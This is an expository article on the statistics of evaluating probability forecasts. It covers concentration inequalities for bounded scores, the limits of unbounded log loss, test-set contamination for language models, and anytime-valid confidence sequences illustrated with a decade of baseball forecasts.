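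The bound has a drawback here too. If an evaluator converts wind speeds from kilometres per hour to knots, every CRPS changes by the same factor, so comparisons between forecasters don't change. No bounded score can scale this way, because a large enough change of units would push any positive loss past the bound. A Gaussian kernel score therefore has a fixed scale, λ, which the evaluator has to choose. With λ = 100, a temperature point forecast that misses by 5 degrees has a loss of 0.22, while one that misses by 30 has a loss of 0.9999, practically the same as for a miss of 60.

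## What can a bounded score establish from a finite sample?

An evaluator who scores a model on n outcomes wants to know its expected score but sees only its average score on those outcomes. The two can differ by chance, since even a good forecaster can face an unusual run of dry days. If the score is bounded, the evaluator can calculate a limit on how far chance is likely to have moved the average, and the limit holds for every model and every distribution of outcomes.

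### Hoeffding's inequality

The standard tool is a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose the losses are independent and each lies between a and b. Then the probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²)

Statisticians call a limit of this kind a concentration inequality. Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

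ε = (b − a) √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 1,000 outcomes and a range of 1, the half-width is 0.043. An evaluator who sees an average one-term Brier loss of 0.200 can report that the expected score lies between 0.157 and 0.243, using a procedure that fails at most 5% of the time. The events need not be alike. If the chance of rain is 0.7 on one day and 0.1 on the next, the interval is for the mean of the expected scores of all the predictions.

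To prove the inequality, let Xᵢ be the i-th loss minus its expected value, and let R = b − a. For any positive λ, the sum of the Xᵢ reaches t exactly when e^(λ × sum) reaches e^(λt). A positive quantity with mean M reaches a level L with probability at most M/L, so

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) × E[e^(λX₁)] × … × E[e^(λXₙ)]

where E means the expected value. Independence is what allows the expected value of the product to split into separate factors.

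The range enters when we bound one of those factors. Take its logarithm and treat it as a function of λ. At λ = 0 the function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance that X would have under a reweighted distribution, one that favours larger losses. Reweighting can't push a loss outside its interval, and a quantity confined to an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4, which it reaches by spending half its time at each end. So the logarithm of each factor is at most λ²R²/8, and

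P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + nλ²R²/8)

The right side is smallest at λ = 4t/(nR²), where it equals exp(−2t²/(nR²)). Substituting t = nε bounds the probability that the average is too high. The same bound holds for averages that are too low, which gives the factor of 2.

Most losses have a variance far below R²/4, so Hoeffding's intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, simulated data that were 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, with limits allowed to fail 5% of the time. Hoeffding's failed about 0.2% of the time. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the true variance, failed 0.6% of the time, and a sharper inequality due to Bentkus failed 1.4% of the time. Much of the extra width comes from the exponential function used in the proof, which Bentkus replaced with one that grows more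 slowly. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) reports that Gaffke's interval is asymptotically efficient, meaning that with enough data it is about as narrow as the interval from the usual normal approximation, but that some other valid interval improves on it.

### How many outcomes does it take?

Halving the half-width takes four times as many outcomes, and so does doubling the range while keeping the half-width fixed. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

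| Score | Range | Half-width with 1,000 outcomes | Outcomes for a half-width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (one-term form), spherical, zero-one | 1 | 0.043 | 18,400 |
| Brier (full form) | 2 | 0.086 | 73,800 |
| Power rule, α = 1.1 | 10 | 0.43 | 1.8 million |
| Log, floored at one in a million | 13.8 | 0.59 | 3.5 million |

A less precise estimate needs far fewer outcomes. For a score with a range of 1, *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) lists 185 outcomes for a half-width of 0.10, 738 for 0.05 and 4,612 for 0.02. The paper is about how often a language model ranks the response that people preferred above the one they rejected. In its worked example, a model agrees with people on 720 of 1,000 pairs, which gives an interval of 0.677 to 0.763 for its true rate of agreement.

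The full Brier score has twice the half-width of the one-term form, but on yes/no events its scores are also twice as large, so the relative precision is the same. Li makes the general point that if the target error is a fixed fraction of the range, the range cancels out of the formula.

Evaluating forecasts with the floored log score takes more outcomes than with the one-term Brier score. A forecaster who gives every yes/no event a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 each time, so a half-width of 0.59 barely separates a skilled forecaster from one who knows nothing. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a model forecasts 0.5. The divergence is 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.082 under the log score. That is twice as large, but the log score's range is nearly 14 times as large, so an evaluator relying on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 45 times as many outcomes to detect the same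 mistake.

### Comparing two models

The difference between two one-term Brier scores can be anything from −1 to 1. That is twice the range of a single score, so with 1,000 outcomes the half-width doubles from 0.043 to 0.086. Because this half-width is calculated from the range, it doesn't account for luck that affects both models. A surprising day worsens both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference, which ought to make comparing two models on the same outcomes easier than judging either alone.

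Suppose every event has a probability of 0.7, model A forecasts 0.7 and model B forecasts 0.75. A's loss is either 0.09 or 0.49, with a variance of 0.0336. A's loss minus B's is either 0.0275 or −0.0725, with a variance of only 0.0021. Hoeffding's inequality can't use this low variance because it accounts only for the range.

Bennett's inequality uses the true variance, which the evaluator doesn't know. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that substituting the sample variance isn't always valid. If a model has a loss of 1 on one outcome in a thousand and 0 on the rest, about 37% of samples of 1,000 contain only losses of 0. The sample variance is then zero, and the evaluator would report a zero-width interval at 0, although the true mean loss is 0.001.

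Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, found how much to add for safety. For independent losses between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected score − average loss ≤ √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The proof first shows that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the sample standard deviation by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). It then substitutes the resulting upper bound on the standard deviation into Bennett's inequality, splitting the permitted failure probability between the two steps. The constant 7/3 is the sum of 2, from the uncertainty about the standard deviation, and 1/3, from Bennett's correction term.

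For a score with range R, the second term is multiplied by R, while the first depends only on the variance. Applying the result once in each direction with δ = 0.025 gives a two-sided 95% interval. For models A and B, with 1,000 outcomes and a sample variance of 0.0021, the two terms are 0.004 and 0.020. The half-width is therefore about 0.025, compared with 0.086 from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 outcomes, the half-widths are 0.0034 and 0.027 respectively, because the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

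Empirical Bernstein bounds aren't always narrower than Hoeffding bounds. For a single score that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the half-width with 1,000 outcomes is 0.057 for empirical Bernstein and 0.043 for Hoeffding. At that sample size and range 1, the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower only if the sample variance is below about 0.12.

If the evaluator has both models' forecasts before the outcomes arrive, a simpler method may do even better. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form of Hoeffding's inequality, in which each loss can have its own interval and the sum of the squared ranges replaces n(b − a)². Once a yes/no event has forecasts f and g, the difference between their one-term Brier scores can take only two values, which are 2|f − g| apart. For A and B that distance is 0.1, and the half-width with 1,000 outcomes falls to 0.0043.

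A's true advantage is 0.0025. Reducing the half-width to that size takes about 2,950 outcomes with a range of 0.1, and 1.18 million with a range of 2. But the narrow interval covers only A's average expected advantage on the sampled events. If the evaluator drew those events from a larger pool of questions and wants to know who would do better on the whole pool, the draw adds randomness, so they need the full range or an empirical Bernstein bound.

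### When the score has no bound

Suppose a model gives probability zero to an event whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. Its expected log loss is infinite. But in about 90% of samples of 1,000 independent trials, the event does not occur, and the model's loss is zero on every trial. A forecaster who states the true probability has a loss of about 0.0001 per trial in those samples, so the model scores slightly better. A small enough positive forecast would produce almost the same observed losses, with a finite expected loss as large as you like.

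No other statistic avoids this problem. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, considered families of distributions that all have finite means, where the mean can be any real number and any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a procedure gives an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 95%, whichever member of the family the data come from. Then, for every member, the interval also contains any other given number with probability at least 95%, so it is useless for locating the mean. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, explains the theorem and notes that it also covers procedures that decide how much data to collect during sampling.

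The proof uses the same idea as the example. Take a distribution with a mean of 0.2, and pick the number 1,000. Mix in, with a weight of one in a million, a second distribution with a mean of about a billion. The mixture has a mean of 1,000, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 draws from it come entirely from the original distribution. The interval has to contain 1,000 in at least 95% of samples from the mixture, so it must also contain 1,000 in at least 94.9% of samples from the original. Making the weight smaller and the second mean larger raises this bound to 95% in the limit.

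*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for outcomes that are unbounded in both directions, but the log loss for a discrete outcome is never negative. The mixing argument still rules out any useful upper limit on the expected loss, because the sample may miss a rare outcome with a very large loss. The evaluator can get a lower limit by capping every observed loss at, say, 5 and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the capped losses. Capping never raises a loss, so a lower limit on the expected capped loss is also a lower limit on the expected loss. An evaluator can therefore use the log score to show that a model is bad, but not to certify that it is good. The difference between two models' log scores has no useful limit in either direction, because a rare event could give either model a very large loss.

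An evaluator can do without a bounded score by assuming something about how often extreme losses occur. Kuchibhotla and Zheng mention limits on how fast the tails of the distribution shrink, and *Can we have it all?* (2025) builds intervals using only restrictions on moments, such as the variance. If the variance of the loss is known to be at most 1, for example, Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% half-width of 0.14 with 1,000 outcomes. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that the evaluator must know this limit in advance. Knowing only that the variance is finite isn't enough, because it could still be arbitrarily large. For the log loss, it is hard to see how an evaluator would get such a limit, because it amounts to a claim about how often the model is disastrously wrong, which is much of what the evaluation was meant to find out.

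When the evaluator can inspect the forecasts, a better option is to bound the log loss using their actual range. If 1,000 yes/no forecasts all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the two possible log losses on each event differ by at most ln 9, or about 2.2. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a half-width of 0.094 for those events, without a floor or any assumption about tails. This method fails if even one forecast is zero, and it cannot be used to generalise to unseen future forecasts.

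A bounded score makes the rare error possible to estimate only by penalizing it very little. Under the one-term Brier score, forecasting zero for the 1-in-10,000 event raises the expected loss by only 0.00000001 over that of an honest forecast. An interval of ±0.043 around the model's average score is valid but far too wide to show whether the model has the rare event right. Detecting the difference through Brier scores would take roughly 740 million outcomes, even using the separate ranges.

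Counting the event directly takes far fewer trials. About 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one occurrence proves that a forecast of zero was wrong. If it doesn't occur in 1,000 trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.3%. Evaluators concerned about a rare disaster should report this count alongside the average score.

### Conditions for a valid interval

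All these intervals depend on the range, independent outcomes and fresh data. The evaluator has to fix the range before looking at the losses. Using the smallest and largest observed losses instead would bring back the rare-event problem, because in nine samples out of ten both are zero and the interval has no width.

Outcomes must be independent to count separately toward the sample size. In *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data*, Dahal and Chattopadhyay (2026) test whether artificial health and survey records preserve the relationships found in real ones. They score each entry in a record between 0 and 1 by comparing its probability, given the rest of the record, with that of the most likely entry. Because one person's answers are related, they average the scores within each record and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the records. This gives a confidence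 interval with a half-width of 0.136 for 100 records and 0.043 for 1,000. If 100 people each answered 50 questions, an evaluator who treated the answers as 5,000 independent outcomes would report a half-width of 0.019 instead of 0.136. Forecasts about the same election or storm raise the same problem. Evaluators need different methods when outcomes depend on earlier ones or when they check the average repeatedly.

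Test data are fresh if nobody has used the outcomes to build or choose the model. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 models on the same 1,000 outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. That low loss is probably partly due to luck, so the usual interval is too narrow. Maurer and Pontil give the standard correction, which divides the permitted failure probability among the candidates. The half-width then rises from 0.043 to 0.064 and covers all 100 models at once, including the winner. This works only if the candidates were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes. Li warns that Hoeffding's inequality does not protect against repeated selection on a benchmark or test data that leaked into training. It also can't correct mislabelled data or a test set that doesn't represent the intended use.

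### Test data the model may have trained on

Future events always provide fresh test data, because nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. Other test data is much harder to keep fresh when a language model has trained on a large part of the internet. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can still learn when the developer may have had the whole test set. Talwar assumes that every score lies between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that the log loss does so only if the predictions are adjusted (some adjustments make the score improper). With fresh data, this assumption gives the usual result that estimating the average score to within α takes a number of outcomes at most proportional to 1/α².

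A model can memorise the answers to old test questions. Two models could both answer every test question correctly, while on all other questions one is always right and the other always wrong. An evaluator who sees only their test answers has to give both the same error rate estimate. If 80% of the questions in real use don't appear in the test set, the true error rates are 0 and 0.8, so the estimate is off by at least 0.4 for one of the models.

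Talwar proves a general version of this. He calls a distribution of inputs amenable if, for any probability below 1, some finite set of inputs has at least that much probability. Given enough data, an evaluator can estimate any bounded score as accurately as they like if the distribution is amenable. Otherwise, they can't do so for any score that distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. Distributions of continuous measurements are not amenable, because every finite set of exact values has probability zero.

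When a few inputs do cover most of the probability, Talwar's evaluator splits the data in two. It uses the first part to list inputs with the model's prediction for each, then averages the model's losses over the second part, assigning the maximum loss of 1 to any input missing from the list. Memorisation does no harm here, because nearly all the inputs the model will face are ones it could have memorised. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Passengers will keep asking how much a monthly pass costs, so the agency needs to test that question even if the answer is widely available online.

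This kind of evaluation can require a lot of data. Suppose 100 yes/no questions cover everything users will ask. For an error of at most 0.15 with 95% confidence, Talwar's formula calls for about 507,000 samples, or 264,000 if every question has one fixed answer. With fresh data, 82 are enough by Hoeffding's inequality. Talwar's formula gives only an upper limit on the number of samples needed, but Talwar shows that in the worst case this number must grow with the number of common inputs. This is because an adversarial model can make its mistakes on inputs that are more common in reality than others that appear equally often in the sample.

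An evaluator may not know whether their inputs are concentrated enough. Talwar gives a second procedure that estimates the concentration from the data and reports an upper and a lower limit on the score. These limits are valid for any distribution, but they stay wide when the inputs are too varied.

Talwar cites two findings on how concentrated real inputs are. In a collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, and 10,000 words for nearly 93%. That seems a reasonable basis for testing how a system pronounces single words. The other finding is that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. This is weaker evidence, because two prompts within the same task can have different correct answers, and a model can have memorised the answer to one without being able to answer the other. Nearly 70% of prompts may also fall outside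 those tasks.

Evaluators can establish more if they can draw fresh unlabelled inputs and query the model on inputs of their choice, but they still need some labelled data. If two different rules fit the labels, a model could be following either one, and no number of queries would reveal which rule is correct. Checking that the model agrees with the labels and nearly follows some rule of the right type is also not enough, because the model could memorise the labelled answers and follow the wrong rule everywhere else.

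Talwar's solution uses a self-corrector, a procedure that infers what the model's answer to one input should be from its answers to others. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and the correct answer is "odd" if some unknown set of positions contains an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. To correct the model's answer to x, the evaluator picks a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. Under any such rule, the correct answer to x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers to r and the second string differ. The evaluator therefore infers an answer to x from the model's answers to those two strings, repeats this for several random strings, and takes the majority result.

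If the model memorised the right answer to x but follows the wrong rule elsewhere, the corrected answer comes from the wrong rule, and the mismatch becomes detectable with enough labelled examples. The evaluator scores the corrected answers on the labelled data, then adds the fraction of fresh inputs on which the model disagrees with its own corrected answers. Apart from a small sampling error, the total is never lower than the model's true expected loss. It can be higher if the model is far from every rule of the assumed type. For strings of d bits, the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d, even though there are 2^d possible inputs.

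This works for a few families of yes-or-no rules with convenient mathematical structure. Nobody has a self-corrector for answering medical questions, and the theorem doesn't cover events that remain uncertain once the input is known. The closest current practice may be shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which Talwar calls somewhat reminiscent of self-correction. He cites experiments in which shuffling alone significantly lowered models' performance.

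Talwar's impossibility result also assumes a developer who would build the most misleading model possible, and he leaves open what milder assumptions would allow. Old test sets may still be good enough for ranking models. He cites work by Recht and colleagues, who found that image classifiers did noticeably worse on fresh images than on the familiar benchmarks, but that their ranking stayed largely the same.

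## How can a score be tracked while outcomes keep arriving?

Hoeffding's inequality suits an evaluator who picks a sample size, waits for that many outcomes and looks at the average score once. Forecasts are rarely evaluated this way. A weather service, for example, gets a new outcome every day, and someone there will probably check the average scores each week to see whether a new model is now doing better than the old one.

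The 2019 World Series shows how little we can conclude from a few outcomes. Choe and Ramdas list several sets of forecasts for its seven games, of which the Washington Nationals won four. The average one-term Brier loss works out at 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight, a website that published statistical forecasts, and 0.295 for betting odds. An imaginary Nationals fan who gave the team a 60% to 80% chance in each game did better, at 0.274, and anyone who said 50% every time would have averaged 0.250. These results don't show that fans know more than bookmakers, but it is harder to say when a gap would justify a conclusion if someone checks the scores after every game and stops once the gap looks convincing.

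### What goes wrong with repeated checks

A 95% interval may miss its target 5% of the time when checked once, at a planned point, but checking after every outcome gives it many chances to miss. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated common tests that should wrongly declare a winner only 5% of the time. The rate rose to as much as 15% when the analyst could stop early. They also describe a less obvious form of early stopping, in which a team tries a method on a small part of its data and runs the full evaluation only if the first results look promising.

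Collecting more data doesn't stop an interval whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n from eventually missing the expected value of the average loss. If the losses are independent with variance σ², their average keeps returning to a distance of about √(2σ² ln ln n/n) from that value, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Since ln ln n grows without limit (very slowly), this distance eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

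Real outcomes are rarely independent either. A storm can last three days, and a pitcher's injury can affect a month of games. Older tests for comparing forecasters make assumptions about this dependence. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test assumes that the pattern of score differences stays stable over time. Giacomini and White's 2006 test lets the pattern change but assumes that the influence of past events fades. Both rely on large-sample approximations and a sample size chosen in advance. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) points out that tests of calibration, which check whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, traditionally require a fixed sample size too.

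### The forecasting game

Choe and Ramdas avoid these assumptions by treating forecasting as a game. For yes/no events, each round t goes as follows:

1. Two forecasters announce probabilities pₜ and qₜ.
2. A player called Reality chooses the true probability rₜ and keeps it secret.
3. The event happens with probability rₜ, and everyone sees the outcome yₜ.

The forecasters may use past outcomes, each other's past forecasts and any private information. The value of rₜ may depend on both forecasts, even in a way designed to make one forecaster do badly, and nothing has to stay constant from round to round.

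The evaluator wants to know the average expected score difference:

Dₜ = (1/t) × the sum over rounds i = 1, …, t of E[S(pᵢ, yᵢ) − S(qᵢ, yᵢ)]

Each expected value uses that round's true probability rᵢ. If the scores are losses, a negative Dₜ means the first forecaster has done better on average. The evaluator can't calculate Dₜ without the true probabilities, but can average the observed differences and work out how far that average is likely to be from Dₜ.

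Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and its true probability is 0.7. Under the one-term Brier score, the first forecaster's loss minus the second's is −0.16 if the event happens and 0.24 if it doesn't, so the expected difference is −0.04. The observed difference is therefore 0.12 below the expected difference with probability 0.7 and 0.28 above it with probability 0.3. These errors average out to zero, as they would for any other true probability.

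The forecasting setup allows for the determinist view that every baseball game has a true probability of either 0 or 1. The expected score difference then equals the observed one in every round, so the interval trivially contains it.

### From a fair game to a confidence sequence

A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair casino. Let Mₜ be the sum of the errors so far, where each error is the observed difference minus the expected one. The next error has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so Mₜ is a martingale even if the rounds aren't independent.

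The next step turns Mₜ into a quantity that is never negative. For a fixed number λ, define

Lₜ = exp(λMₜ − λ²t/2)

with L₀ = 1. Each round multiplies L by exp(λX − λ²/2), where X is the new error. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality showed that e^(λX) has an expected value of at most e^(λ²R²/8) when X lies in an interval of length R. A one-term Brier difference lies between −1 and 1, so R = 2 and the multiplier has an expected value of at most 1. Hoeffding needed independence to split the expected value of a product into factors. Here it is enough that each factor averages at most 1 given the past. L can therefore stay level or fall on average, but we never expect it to grow. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

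Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, if a process is never negative, starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, a gambler might enter a casino with $1, play games that are fair or worse, and leave on reaching $20. Their expected wealth on leaving can't exceed $1, so their chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

So with probability at least 1 − α, Lₜ stays below 1/α forever. Taking logarithms gives

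Mₜ < ln(1/α)/λ + λt/2 for every t

Dividing by t limits how far the average observed difference can exceed Dₜ, and the same argument with the signs reversed limits how far it can fall below. Together, these limits give a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain their targets. The evaluator can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Monitoring a running system requires the same flexibility.

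With a single λ, the limit on Mₜ is a straight line in t. If we choose λ = 0.086 and allow each side to fail 2.5% of the time, the half-width at 1,000 outcomes is 0.086, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single look planned at that point. At other times, the half-width is wider than Hoeffding's. Dividing the limit by t leaves a constant term, λ/2, so the half-width can't fall below 0.043 however much data arrives.

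Averaging over many values of λ fixes this. An average of processes that are never expected to grow is itself never expected to grow, so Ville's inequality still applies. If λ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, the average of Lₜ works out as

√(ρ/(t + ρ)) × exp(Mₜ²/(2(t + ρ)))

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for Mₜ gives the normal-mixture boundary, which Herbert Robbins published in 1970. The half-width for the average difference is

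√((t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ)))/t

The evaluator chooses ρ in advance to decide which sample sizes get the narrowest intervals. For one-term Brier differences at 95% confidence, the half-widths are:

| Outcomes | One planned look | Straight line tuned to 1,000 | Normal mixture, ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.472 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
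| 100,000 | 0.0086 | 0.043 | 0.011 |

At 1,000 outcomes, an interval that allows checking at any time is about 12% wider than one that doesn't. The crude alternative is to plan for 1,000 checks and divide the 5% failure probability equally among them. This gives a half-width of 0.146 and no guarantee after the thousandth outcome.

The same method can track a single model's score. A one-term Brier loss has half the range of the difference between two such losses, so with ρ rescaled to match, the half-width at 1,000 outcomes is 0.048.

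### Adapting to the variance

The normal mixture uses only the range of the scores, so it wastes data when two models make similar forecasts. Choe and Ramdas's main theorem replaces the number of rounds with a measure of how much the differences have actually varied:

V̂ₜ = the sum over rounds of (dᵢ − γᵢ)²

Here dᵢ is the observed score difference in round i, and γᵢ is a guess at it that the evaluator makes beforehand, usually the average of the earlier differences. The new process is exp(λMₜ − ψ(λ)V̂ₜ), with

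ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ)/c²

where c is the range of the differences (2 for one-term Brier scores) and λ is at least 0 and below 1/c. For small λ, ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2, so V̂ₜ plays the part that t played before.

The proof uses an inequality from Fan and colleagues, exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx, which holds whenever x ≥ −c. Here x = d − γ is the amount by which the guess was wrong, and μ is the expected difference. The right side then has an expected value of 1 + z, where z = λ(μ − γ). We multiply both sides by e^(−z) to measure the error from μ instead of from γ. The expected multiplier for the round is then at most e^(−z)(1 + z), which can't exceed 1 because 1 + z ≤ e^z. This limit holds whether the guess is good or bad, so a bad guess makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it.

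We still need a boundary for this process. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct one by "stitching". They divide the values of V̂ₜ into stretches, each η times as long as the one before, and find a good straight line for each stretch. They share the permitted failure probability among the stretches so that the total is at most α, and draw a smooth curve above all the lines. For a one-sided limit on Mₜ, the curve is

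u(v) = √(k₁²vℓ + k₂²c²ℓ²) + k₂cℓ

where

ℓ = s ln ln(ηv/m) + ln(ζ(s)/(α(ln η)ˢ))

k₁ = (η^(1/4) + η^(−1/4))/√2

k₂ = (√η + 1)/2

and v is V̂ₜ or m, whichever is larger. The symbol ζ(s) stands for the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and s, which must exceed 1, controls how quickly the later stretches' shares of α shrink. With the settings η = 2, s = 1.4 and m = 1, k₁ is about 1.44, k₂ about 1.21 and ζ(s) about 3.11. A two-sided interval uses α/2 on each side and has half-width u(V̂ₜ)/t. (A shortened formula later in the same paper gives a narrower boundary than the theorem proves, so anyone writing code should use the full one.)

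Models A and B from the previous section forecast 0.7 and 0.75 for events with a probability of 0.7. Their score differences have a variance of 0.0021, so V̂ₜ is about 2.1 after 1,000 outcomes. The stitched half-width is 0.029, compared with 0.096 for the normal mixture and 0.025 for Maurer and Pontil's bound at a single planned look. After 10,000 outcomes, these half-widths are 0.0042, 0.033 and 0.0034, respectively.

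An evaluator who sees both forecasts before each outcome can again get a narrower interval by using each difference's own range, 2|pᵢ − qᵢ|. The normal mixture remains valid if the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² replaces t. For A and B, with ρ = 0.25, the interval's half-width is 0.0048 at 1,000 outcomes. It shrinks to 0.0025, the size of A's true advantage, after about 4,000 outcomes, whereas an evaluator who looks only once, at a planned time, needs 2,950.

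Stitching has the best possible growth rate in the long run, but this advantage can take a very long time to appear. If the evaluator uses only the range and sets V̂ₜ = t, the stitched curve simplifies to 1.7√(t(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))). At 1,000 outcomes this gives a 95% half-width of 0.130, against 0.096 for the normal mixture with ρ = 100, and the stitched curve becomes narrower only after more than 70 million outcomes. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is essential.

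Choe and Ramdas's default boundary for the variance-adaptive sequence is another mixture, which has to be solved for numerically. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, December 2025) gives an explicit formula for quantities between 0 and 1. An evaluator can rescale a score difference to that range, then double the interval's half-width to return to the original scale. Chugg and Ramdas swap the roles of λ and x in Fan's inequality, so the data enter through ψ and the remaining parameter is easy to average over. In their experiments, this gave the narrowest explicit intervals they had found for a drifting average, up to about a million observations. A stitched variant has a better long-run rate, but the benefit appears only at very large sample sizes.

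An earlier formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas gives narrower intervals with fewer than roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, but it requires the expected value to stay constant, which is a strong assumption for a score difference. The new formula gives wider intervals than one that uses the true variance. For independent losses that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the limiting width is about 24% larger. For models A and B it is only about 1% larger, because their rescaled differences stay close to the mean.

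Choe and Ramdas tested their sequences on 10,000 simulated outcomes whose true probability jumped several times. One forecaster gave probabilities of roughly 0.8 for the first 6,000 rounds and 0.2 afterwards, and the other did the reverse, both with random noise. Over repeated simulations, the chance that an ordinary 95% interval had missed at least once rose far above 5% and kept rising. Their own sequences never missed, which suggests they were wider than necessary.

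### Ten years of baseball

The real test used 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Choe and Ramdas compared four forecasters with probabilities derived from closing betting odds, using the one-term Brier score. The 95% intervals after the last game are:

| Forecaster | Average expected loss above that of the betting odds |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
| Each team's adjusted win percentage | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
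| 50% for every game | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| K29, an algorithm designed to produce calibrated forecasts | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

The odds scored better than all the other forecasts, but baseball is so unpredictable that even the best forecasts barely improved on always saying 50%. The average expected loss of the odds was between about 0.239 and 0.243, compared with 0.25 for the constant 50% forecast. FiveThirtyEight's observed improvement over the 50% forecast was roughly four fifths of the odds' improvement, and K29 did worse than the 50% forecast.

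The variance-adaptive sequence was needed to detect a difference between the two sets of forecasts. FiveThirtyEight's observed disadvantage was about 0.0016. Even after all 25,165 games, the normal mixture with ρ = 100 would have had a half-width of 0.021, too wide to detect a difference that small.

The result applies to the published forecasts, not to the methods that produced them. Closing odds can reflect late news about injuries or line-ups, and the analysis does not try to separate better judgement from better information. It also does not show whether the bettors made a profit.

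Choe and Ramdas measure the evidence against a hypothesis directly with an e-process, a quantity that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops. It behaves like the wealth of someone betting against the hypothesis. To test whether FiveThirtyEight was at least as good as the odds on average at every point, they take the variance-adaptive process and leave out the unknown expected differences. If the hypothesis is true, leaving them out can only make the process smaller, so Ville's inequality still holds.

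After the last game, the e-process stood at 2,979. Someone betting $1 against FiveThirtyEight would have ended up with almost $3,000. The reciprocal of the e-process, about 0.0003, is a valid p-value even if the evaluator had checked the results after every game. The 95% sequence excludes zero when the e-process for either side passes 40, so both methods show the odds ahead from roughly the 10,000th game onwards.

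They repeated the comparison with the log score, using Winkler's normalised difference. Because that difference is bounded on only one side, they got a one-sided bound for each forecaster. The odds scored best again, and FiveThirtyEight came closest.

### Better on average, or better every time?

Henzi and Ziegel had already built e-values (the value of an e-process at a single point) for comparing forecasters, but they tested a different hypothesis, which was that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every round.

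Suppose an established model gives a 0.4 chance of rain and a challenger gives 0.6. Under the Brier score, the established model has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability is below 0.5. If the established model is at least as good as the challenger, the true probability is at most 0.5, so a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.2 if it rains and by 0.8 if it stays dry isn't expected to gain. If the challenger's probability is correct, the stake grows by 4% per round on average. Multiplying the results over many rounds gives an e-process, and if the challenger's probability is correct in every round, it typically takes about 150 rounds to turn $1 into $20.

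This test also works for the log score. The tipping point is still 0.5 for these two forecasts, but in general it differs from the midpoint between the forecasts unless they are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. The score doesn't need to be bounded as long as both forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1, because each bet has only two possible results and Henzi and Ziegel's formula scales the bet so that neither is negative.

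A test can reject the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as another every time, even when that forecaster is much better on average. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster whose expected loss is 0.1 lower than a rival's on Sundays and 1 higher on every other day. The claim that the rival is at least as good every time is false because of the Sundays, so a powerful test will reject it. But over a full week, the first forecaster's expected loss is 0.84 higher per day than the rival's, so anyone who takes the rejection to mean that the first forecaster is better has picked the wrong one.

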